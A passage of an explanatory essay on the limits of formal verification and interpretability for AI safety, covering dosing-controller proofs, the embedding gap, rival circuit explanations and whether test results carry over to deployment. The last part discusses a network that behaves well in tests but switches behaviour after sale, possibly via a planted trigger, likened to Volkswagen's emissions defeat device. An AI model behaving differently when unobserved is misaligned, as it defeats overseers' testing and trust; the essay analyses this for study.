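The model of the body is also very simple, with a single container and a drug that the patient swallows. Doctors give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model also fixes each patient's absorption and elimination rates, but vancomycin can damage the kidneys, which eliminate it. If the body absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour, a dose peaks at 77% of D/V. If kidney damage then halves the elimination rate, the same dose peaks at 85%. In a patient with no vancomycin already in the blood, a dose calculated from the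 original rate to just reach the limit would exceed it by about 10%.

The theorem also has a gap, because its total counts only the doses the controller has given. Drug already in the blood affects the choice of the first dose but isn't counted after that. The argument should still work with that drug included, but a proof checker can't detect that a quantity is missing from the theorem's statement. Rocq also accepts the verifier's result without a proof it could check.

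Still, a pharmacologist can read this requirement, object that it sets no minimum, and measure how far the model departs from real patients. Nobody can evaluate a requirement about pedestrians in this way until someone specifies how pedestrians correspond to pixels.

### A second network in place of the world

One way to make that connection is to train another network to draw the pictures. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. It draws what a car's camera would see if another vehicle were that far ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every input in a small range.

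The property now refers to a distance, which people understand, but a learned network checks whether the picture shows that distance. Suppose the generator draws the vehicle 30 metres away when the input is 20 metres, and the second network wrongly estimates 20 metres from such pictures. The proof succeeds although both networks are wrong. Such matching errors are plausible because developers train the two networks together.

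Another benchmark from the competition feeds the output of an image generator into a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers could therefore state requirements in metres and degrees, such as steering back towards the centre line when the aircraft is too far left. The benchmark checks only that the steering output stays within a margin of the result of a simple formula.

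A proof for such a system covers every picture the generator can draw. But the generator has only a handful of inputs, while a picture has a thousand or more brightness values, so a real photograph will almost never exactly match a generated one. Engineers would also have to prove that the controller tolerates the difference between a real photograph and the nearest generated one, and then measure how large that difference gets. If the generator learned only from pictures of dry tarmac, measurements on dry days won't show how large the difference gets in the rain. The proof removes the need to test every position of the aircraft, but engineers still need test evidence about the generator.

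### Sentences and the embedding gap

Language poses a similar problem. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) discusses proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. To comply, the chatbot has to recognise every form of the question, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?", and no one can list them all.

A verifier checks regions of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences, rather than the sentences themselves, as in the safeNLP benchmark. Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues give the simple example of a program that encodes "No" as 1 and "Yes" as 0. A verifier will typically check the whole range from 0 to 1, although 0.97 means nothing. Researchers call this mismatch the *embedding gap*.

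Because of the gap, a region may contain hardly any sentences, so a proof about infinitely many points may cover almost nothing a user could type. Casadio and colleagues found that small regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences with the intended meaning. Verification quickly gets harder as the regions grow. In safeNLP, each sentence is represented by 30 numbers, so making a box 10% longer in every dimension multiplies its volume by about 17.

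A region may also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both embeddings lie in a region where a verifier has proved robustness, the network is certain to misclassify the rephrased sentence. The faint pedestrian is an example of the same problem, but the problem is harder to check for in text because there is no general way to turn a point in the embedding space back into a sentence, whereas anyone can look at a picture in the region.

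Casadio and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing boxes around groups of paraphrases and rotating the boxes to fit more closely. These boxes were easier to verify than fixed-size regions around single sentences, and they also contained more unseen paraphrases. Training the classifier on the same boxes helped further. But the proof is limited by how well the paraphrases are chosen, and the researchers rely partly on human judgement to decide which ones keep the original meaning.

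### Specifications written in learned concepts

People who can't define a pedestrian in pixels could perhaps use a definition that a model has learned. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for writing specifications of image classifiers using words such as "wheels" and "ears". One requirement is that the concept "wheels" be stronger than the concept "ears" in any picture the classifier labels "truck".

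The strengths come from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that the lists for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. The researchers average CLIP's lists for several captions about wheels to get a direction for "wheels". The strength of the concept in a picture is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the picture's list, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

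Running a verifier on all of CLIP would be too slow, so the researchers use a single weighted sum to convert the classifier's internal representation of the picture into an approximation of CLIP's list. They tried this on a classifier with ten classes.

This language can express the requirement that the car's classifier must not answer "clear road" if "pedestrian" is stronger in the picture than "shadow", "lamp post" and other listed concepts. But the strength of "pedestrian" depends on the classifier's own internal representation. If its early layers lose the information about a person on a mobility scooter, the converted list will probably lack the person too. The condition about "pedestrian" is then false, so the network satisfies the requirement even if it answers "clear road". Using CLIP's own representation of the picture would avoid this particular failure but make the proof much harder,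 and CLIP can also miss people.

Mangal and colleagues checked statistically that their concept strengths agree with what people see, so their proofs depend on a measured error rate of the kind discussed earlier. They also carry out the proofs in the space of internal representations, where some points may not correspond to any picture, so the embedding gap applies here too.

More recent work takes the concepts from a model's written output. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a model writes a report on a medical image, giving its findings and a diagnosis. Software translates the findings into logical facts, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under a fixed set of medical rules. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians corrected them.

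The solver can catch a diagnosis that the findings don't support. However, if the model overlooks a shadow on a lung, the findings won't include it, and the solver may accept a conclusion that the patient is healthy because it follows from the remaining findings. The paper deliberately separates reasoning from perception, and its guarantees cover only the reasoning. They are still useful because doctors can read the rules and dispute them.

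### Dickson's objection

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that these difficulties are general. He mainly criticized the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) to prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Dickson wrote that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic model of the physical world.

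One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to roughly 40%.

Biology is harder. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce more than a billion terabytes. For misinformation,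 it isn't even clear what to model, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

Advocates replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than they had made. Agustín Martínez Suñé pointed out that the plan allows for probabilistic guarantees. Another commenter noted that the proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make listed pathogens, which requires a list of those pathogens but no simulation of the body.

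Nora Ammann, a co-author of the plan, gave the fullest answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a world model only has to be a *sound over-approximation*, meaning it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for more. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. If a system is safe in every case such a model allows, it is safe in the real one. A run-time monitor can trigger a fallback if incoming data contradict the model.

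This answers Dickson's demand for complete simulation. The dosing proof covers any number of doses without simulating any of them, because it needs only an upper bound on each peak. But an over-approximation can be too cautious to use. Suppose a car must be stationary whenever anyone could be in its path, and in the model any person can run at 3 metres per second in any direction. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path could enter it in 0.67 seconds. To stop in that time, with the half-second delay and the braking of 5 metres per second squared from the previous section, the car could go no faster than 0.83 metres per second, or 3 km/h. To let the car drive past a pavement at a normal speed, the maker has to assume that most people will stay on the pavement, and the guarantee fails if one of them steps into the car's path.

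Ammann's answer on biology has a different weakness, because it misses one of the harms Dickson described. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This is far less work than simulating a body, though she accepts that it would also block some useful gene therapies. But one of Dickson's examples was a harmful sequence that someone inserts directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a rule about how viruses enter cells doesn't cover that.

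One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The complaint about monitoring is unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Ammann had already conceded much of this point, writing that specifying safety formally for chatbots "seems intractable", though she considers the approach promising for electrical grids and supply chains.

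They also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson expected it to help with proofs but much less with models and specifications, which he considered the hardest parts. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models and specifications. AI systems now routinely produce long formal proofs, as both anticipated, but there is less evidence about specifications. The medical rules that GPT-5.2 drafted modestly support Ammann's view, but clinical guidelines were available as a starting point, and no comparable guidelines define fraud or manipulation.

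### A test that could settle it

Both sides could learn from specifications published before a system goes into use. Investigators would later collect the system's serious failures and count how many violate the specification. They would also have to count how often harmless behaviour violates it, because every failure would violate a rule that forbade everything.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how many failures investigators would need. If 30 independent failures all violated the specification, it could still miss up to about 10% of such failures, and with 300 it could miss up to about 1%. Waiting for 300 serious accidents to validate a rule would be unacceptable, so investigators would want to include near misses and failures in simulation.

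If the developer has proved that the system meets the specification, a failure helps locate the mistake. Suppose a patient on the dosing controller suffers kidney damage. If the drug level passed the limit, the model of the body was wrong or the proof had a gap. If the level stayed below the limit, the limit was too high or the specification omitted another cause of harm. Doctors already have some evidence linking drug levels to harm. Sirman and colleagues cite a study in which 31.7% of patients on vancomycin developed kidney damage and high drug levels independently predicted death, so a limit on the level addresses a real harm.

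For cars, a rule about distance looks more promising than robustness. The 2018 crash in Tempe would have violated a requirement to stop before any obstacle, however the software labeled the woman with the bicycle. A requirement that the model be robust around its training pictures would almost certainly not have covered that scene. It is easy to pick the right rule after an accident, so the specification has to be written beforehand.

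The maker of an AI agent could run the same test on a narrow rule, such as never spending money without approval, and count how many of the agent's harmful incidents involved breaking it. If most of the harm comes from what the agent tells people, that count will be low no matter how good the provers are.

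## Whether a network contains one algorithm, and in whose concepts

Everyone who has a network's weights can agree on its arithmetic, but a reviewer can't judge billions of multiplications one by one. To approve a network by reading it, the reviewer needs a shorter description, such as "this network counts brackets by averaging". Several short descriptions may fit the same arithmetic but lead to different expectations about untested inputs. It may also be that none fits, or that the only good ones use categories people have no words for.

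### What "this network computes A" means

Two procedures can give the same output for every input, so outputs alone can't show which one a network uses. Researchers therefore pair the network's internal values with the variables of a proposed algorithm, make corresponding changes to both, and check whether the outputs still match. If they match for every such change, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

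They illustrate the idea with a small network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It compares the first two inputs, compares the last two, and decides whether the two comparisons have the same result. A simpler network for the same task is

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

output = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) + ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

An output of 0 means yes and 1 means no. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". We pair the first variable with h1 and h2, and count it as true when h1 equals h2. To test this, we run the network on one input, replace its h1 and h2 with the values from a run on another input, and let the calculation continue. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*.

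| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 (no) |
| Input (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 (no) |
| First input, with h1 and h2 from the second | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |

The algorithm predicts the last row. After the swap, neither pair counts as matching, so the two comparisons agree and the answer is yes.

A rival algorithm compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, then checks whether those results agree. Both algorithms output yes exactly when the number of ones is even, so they give the same answer on all 16 inputs and ordinary testing can't distinguish them. But the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both make all four h values zero, although x1 equals x3 only in the first. The h values therefore don't determine whether x1 equals x3, so no pairing with them fits the rival algorithm, and the test rules it out.

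### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

The test is often much less decisive. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual ways to explain a network. The first is to look for a circuit that does the task by itself and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 536 consistent interpretations of each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for a place in the network that passes the swap test. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

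Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks.

These totals exaggerate the problem for safety, because they count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. A reviewer who wants to predict a network's outputs may not care which neurons compute them. But because two different algorithms passed for XOR, it is still unclear how the network reaches its answer.

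### When the mapping does the computing

Large networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. So before swapping values, researchers convert a layer's values into new coordinates with a reversible mapping, which they train to make the algorithm fit as well as possible. The simplest such mapping is a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test means almost nothing if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. If an algorithm gives the same outputs as a network, then under a few technical conditions, some mapping makes the algorithm fit the network perfectly. The main condition is that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs. The four-input network above fails this condition, but language models seem to come close to meeting it. A complex enough mapping can then act like a lookup table, turning each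 combination of swapped values into an internal state that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts.

The researchers showed that this also happens in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a complex mapping, it passed the swap test almost perfectly on untrained models with random weights, so the mapping itself must have been doing the task.

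However, the mapping failed when the researchers trained it on some names and tested it on others. This gives reviewers a way to detect an empty explanation, since an account of how the model works should also hold for names the mapping was not trained on. Geiger and colleagues likewise accept that unrestricted mappings make the test trivial, and argue that researchers should judge explanations by how well they generalise and predict.

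Another remedy is to allow only simple mappings. When the mappings were limited to rotations, the algorithm fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that even simple mappings can mislead. Suppose a model records the gender of a sentence's subject in a value u, which it never uses, and chooses the verb from another value v, writing "is" when v is negative and "are" when v is positive.

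| Sentence | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| First sentence after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The swap replaces a single coordinate, the sum u + v, with its value from the second sentence and leaves the difference u − v unchanged. The verb changes to "are" because the mapping combines two values that the model keeps separate. This wrongly suggests that the model makes verbs plural for women. Running the model on the unaltered second sentence exposes this particular mistake, but a standard search method found similar false features in two more realistic tasks, verb agreement and two-digit addition.

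### Clocks and pizzas

Different training runs can also produce different algorithms for the same task. An earlier section described a network that adds modulo 113 by rotating through angles, as if on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some use another method.

The other method, which the researchers call "pizza", treats the two inputs as points on a circle, like numbers on a clock face, and finds the midpoint of the straight line between them. On a clock, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This is a problem for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, have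 the same midpoint but different sums.

The earlier network's method, which they call "clock", gives a possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The pizza method multiplies this by an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers in order around the circle, it falls to 0.027 for two numbers that are 29 apart.

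Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight both inputs equally. When they isolated single circles in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. Combining several circles makes up for the weakness of the pizza method. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle, 91% with three, and 100% with all six. Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that learned the task, only about a third of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles.

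Later researchers disputed the distinction. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and re-examined the two that Zhong's team had published. They studied the shape formed by all the neurons that share a frequency, rather than interpreting neurons one at a time. In both published networks, the shape was the filled disc that the pizza method produces, and they concluded that the clock method does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and describes both kinds of network as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders.

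Zhong's team measured a difference between their two networks: the scores of one depended much more on the distance between the inputs. The dispute is over whether this makes them two algorithms or two versions of one. The answer hardly matters to the safety of these networks, since a computer can check all 3,481 pairs. It would matter to someone testing a network too large to check this way, because only the pizza account predicts that errors will cluster where the inputs are nearly opposite.

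### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers have since found the same ambiguity in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for circuits that could choose the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off.

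This may reflect the search method as much as GPT-2 itself. The optimiser can choose from more than 30,000 connections, so it might assemble a working circuit from parts that normally do something else, much as a complex mapping can supply a missing algorithm. Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained.

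In another case, circuits that looked different turned out to work in much the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of words. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but connections found only with one kind of word also helped the models copy the other kinds. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two distinct rules, and the tests distinguished them.

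More worryingly, Mahale (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity* that analyses of the same model can give conflicting explanations. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same description. He ran circuit discovery on the smallest version of GPT-2 with 15,840 combinations of settings from published tools. About half of the combinations produced a circuit, and he turned each circuit into a standard statement. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributed the choice of name mainly to the model's early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it to the late layers.

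The circuits were not interchangeable either. Two circuits got the same examples right and wrong barely more often than chance would predict, partly because many were poor explanations. A third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. An auditor could reject those without choosing between rival accounts. But even the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, made errors on different examples, and errors are what a safety reviewer most needs to predict.

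### Choosing between explanations

Preferring the simplest explanation that passes the tests requires choosing a measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that simplicity can mean the number of parts, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and that these measures may rank explanations differently.

The simplest explanation of a network can also be wrong in a way that matters for safety. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal values, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces every output. These two circuits are equally simple, and both are simpler than the actual algorithm, which uses both values. If X means "the user asks for a poison recipe" and an output of 1 means the model supplies it, a reviewer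 who accepts the circuit containing A and disables A will leave the behaviour unchanged, because B still triggers it.

More experiments can solve this problem. If we set A to 0 and leave B alone, the circuit containing only A predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1 when X is 1. Setting B to 0 refutes the circuit containing only B in the same way, which leaves only the account that includes both values.

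Real models have this kind of redundancy too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba, in the example). He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the model's preference. This was less common when the model had been confident of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for confidence after seeing some of the results.

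Yavuz also found that a group of neurons can pass several standard checks without carrying the information it appears to carry. In a model choosing the capital of a country, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed nothing. The model needed the neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they held information about the country.

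Méloux and colleagues discuss a less strict response, which is to accept several explanations as long as they let researchers predict and control the model well. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison holds for safety only if the explanations agree on every input that matters, and researchers have usually checked them on far fewer inputs.

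### Human categories and machine categories

Even a unique explanation is useful to human reviewers only if they can understand its terms. Some researchers expect capable models to develop categories much like ours because they learn about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as similar. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that counts as strong agreement.

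Du and colleagues compared models with people more directly in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). They asked models millions of times which of three objects was the odd one out. They used the answers to derive 66 dimensions that organise 1,854 everyday objects. People could interpret most of these dimensions, for example as relating to animals or food. These models learned from text that people wrote, so the result doesn't show that a model would arrive at such categories on its own.

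The chess program AlphaZero is a better test of that, because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could predict many human chess concepts, such as the balance of pieces, from the network's internal values.

AlphaZero also uses ideas that human players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched its internal values for directions that correspond to concepts. They kept only the concepts that they could teach to another chess network and that did not appear in human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and did better on new positions.

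This suggests that people can learn at least some machine concepts. But all four players followed the same course, so practice may explain part of the gain, and the researchers had already discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn. The study therefore doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human players. It also relied on some of the best players in the world, and a safety reviewer may not have comparable experts.

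Image classifiers can rely on patterns that people don't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from ten classes and altered each one slightly, so that a trained network assigned it to a different class chosen at random. They then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so most of the labels were wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary, unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the faint alterations, so these contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs. Describing such a classifier only in terms of ears and whiskers would leave out part of what determines its answers.

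This problem would remain even if different models converged on the same algorithm. The networks that learn modular addition may all use one algorithm, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue, but it involves waves and circles, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 59 if the sum is 59 or more. People can follow the networks' method because they already know trigonometry.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words where people have no suitable concept. The method adds a new word to a language model and trains only the numbers that represent it. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. In follow-up work the same year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words and found some "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that had a similar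 effect on the model but seemed to people unrelated to the new word. Someone can therefore use a new word to control a model without understanding what it means to the model. For safety, people would also need to predict which cases the word covers.

### When the disagreement matters

Rival explanations of a network are harmless if all of them rule out the dangerous behaviour. Suppose one explanation of a drug-dosing network is that it calculates the largest safe dose and halves it, and another is that it looks up a dose in a table whose entries are all below the safe limit. A doctor could approve the network without knowing which explanation is right, as long as at least one of them is.

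The bracket-counting model described earlier shows how rival explanations can become dangerous. "It counts the brackets" and "it averages them" predict the same outputs for short lists, but only the second predicts that the model will fail on long ones. Until a test tells the two apart, a reviewer should assume the less favourable explanation. Here a single long list would be enough to do so, and the explanations' disagreement about long lists is what identifies this as the most useful test.

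That approach has two weaknesses. A reviewer can compare only explanations somebody has thought of, and nobody can list every candidate for a large model the way Méloux and colleagues did for six neurons. Some explanations may also differ only on inputs nobody can produce in advance, such as convincing evidence that the year is 2032.

How much this matters depends on how people use the explanation. A formal proof about a network's outputs holds whichever explanation is right, and in the compact proofs described earlier, a poor explanation could only weaken the guarantee. Measured error rates and external safeguards don't depend on an explanation either. The problem is most serious for people who want to approve a model because they have read its algorithm, or to make it safe by removing the part responsible for a behaviour. Those who remove a part would then have to search for others that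 can do the same job.

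## Whether proofs and test results hold for the model in use

Reviewers test a model, read its algorithm or prove things about it before people rely on it, and usually in a different setting. They therefore need a reason to think their findings will still hold for the model in use.

Ladkin raised this problem in the message that opened the 2017 mailing-list argument about algorithms. He imagined a self-driving car whose neural network must detect and avoid small children who run into the road. The world's best programmers built it and swear they did it properly, and it has worked as hoped in a million test cases. Ladkin asked what the owner could conclude statistically about the next ten real cases, in which the car might drive at the children instead.

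A million tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, but only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Ladkin described his question as a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

In Goodman's puzzle, a thing is "grue" if it is green until a certain date and blue from then on. Ladkin sets the date at midnight on July 30, 2017. Every emerald observed before then was green, and so also fitted the definition of "grue". Those observations therefore supported "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two statements predict different colours for August. In the same way, a million successful tests before a car is sold fit both "the car avoids children" and "the car avoids children until the owner takes possession, and then aims at them".

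Call these two statements A and B. Both predict that the car will pass every test before the sale, so the test record can't change their relative odds:

P(A given the record) / P(B given the record) = P(A) / P(B)

Even a billion tests should not change how likely someone thinks B is relative to A, whether they started out thinking B equally likely or a million times less likely.

### An objection to every prediction

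The argument applies equally to everyday predictions. An examiner who watches a learner drive for 40 minutes can't rule out, from that alone, that the learner will drive carefully only until the licence arrives. Likewise, a mechanic's test of a set of brakes doesn't rule out that they will fail afterwards. The argument shows that observed behaviour alone never justifies trusting such predictions. People still reasonably trust licensed drivers and tested brakes, so the argument is no reason to trust a tested network less than those.

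Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue until the date and green from then on. Someone who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue until the date and bleen from then on", and would find our word the odd one. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions, but that helps little with a new kind of machine. Engineers can instead ask what would cause the machine's behavior to change.

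Unlike brakes, Ladkin's network might contain something that responds to a change of owner. If its weights are fixed and its only input is the camera picture, it will give the same output for a given picture before and after the sale, apart from the rounding differences described below. Its behaviour can then change only if the pictures do, which they probably will, since the owner may drive in other streets, in lower sun and with a dirtier lens. A network that also receives the date or the car's position could respond to the sale more directly.

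How the makers produced the network also matters. Training adjusts the weights to fit examples, and a switch that turns on at the sale would not improve the fit to a collection of street scenes. A network could still contain one by a bizarre accident or because somebody planted it. A network that fails in low sun is much more plausible, because training does not penalise failures in conditions that the examples lack.

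Some makers have a motive to plant such a switch. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept passing laboratory tests of the same kind, so more of them would not have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

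Ladkin similarly concluded that people have to know something about how the algorithm behaves before they can infer anything from its record. He pointed out that engineers make statistical predictions about *renewal processes*, in which, for example, an identical new part replaces each one that fails. Even there, they generally need 10 to 100 accumulated years of operation to reach the confidence now required. They can use this history because they know each new part starts in the same condition as the last, but Ladkin called deep learning "almost the exact opposite".

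However, an owner needs to know less than a full explanation of the network would provide. They can establish that the network does not take the date as an input, or that the test pictures included some taken when the sun was low, without tracing every weight.

### Networks with equal scores

A model can behave differently in use than it did in tests, even without any fraud. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a general cause. Many solutions usually fit the training examples equally well, and the developer gets one of them more or less by chance.

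They introduced the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes the disease to β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and a fraction γ of the infected recover each day. Early on, the number of infected people grows as e^((β − γ)t), so early case counts can be used to estimate only the difference β − γ. The table shows two epidemics that look the same at first, with values chosen for illustration.

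| β | γ | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9% |

More early case counts would not help a forecaster choose between the two epidemics. But people stay infectious for ten days on average in the first and about three in the second, so a doctor can find out which is right by following a few patients.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. Networks for detecting eye disease agreed closely on pictures from camera types in the training data, but much less on pictures from a type that was missing from it.

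Language models can differ even more. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of Google's BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested each copy on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, a difference that the standard test did not reveal.

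Examining a network's internals can sometimes help predict how it will behave on new kinds of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Victoria Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial task that several rules could solve. The models followed different rules on new kinds of input, and the researchers could often predict which rule a model would follow from its attention patterns on familiar inputs. The predictions worked even where experiments suggested that the model did not use those patterns to follow the rule. A reviewer could therefore use such patterns without a correct explanation of the mechanism, but would first need many comparable models whose behaviour on the new inputs was already known.

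### Superhuman Go programs

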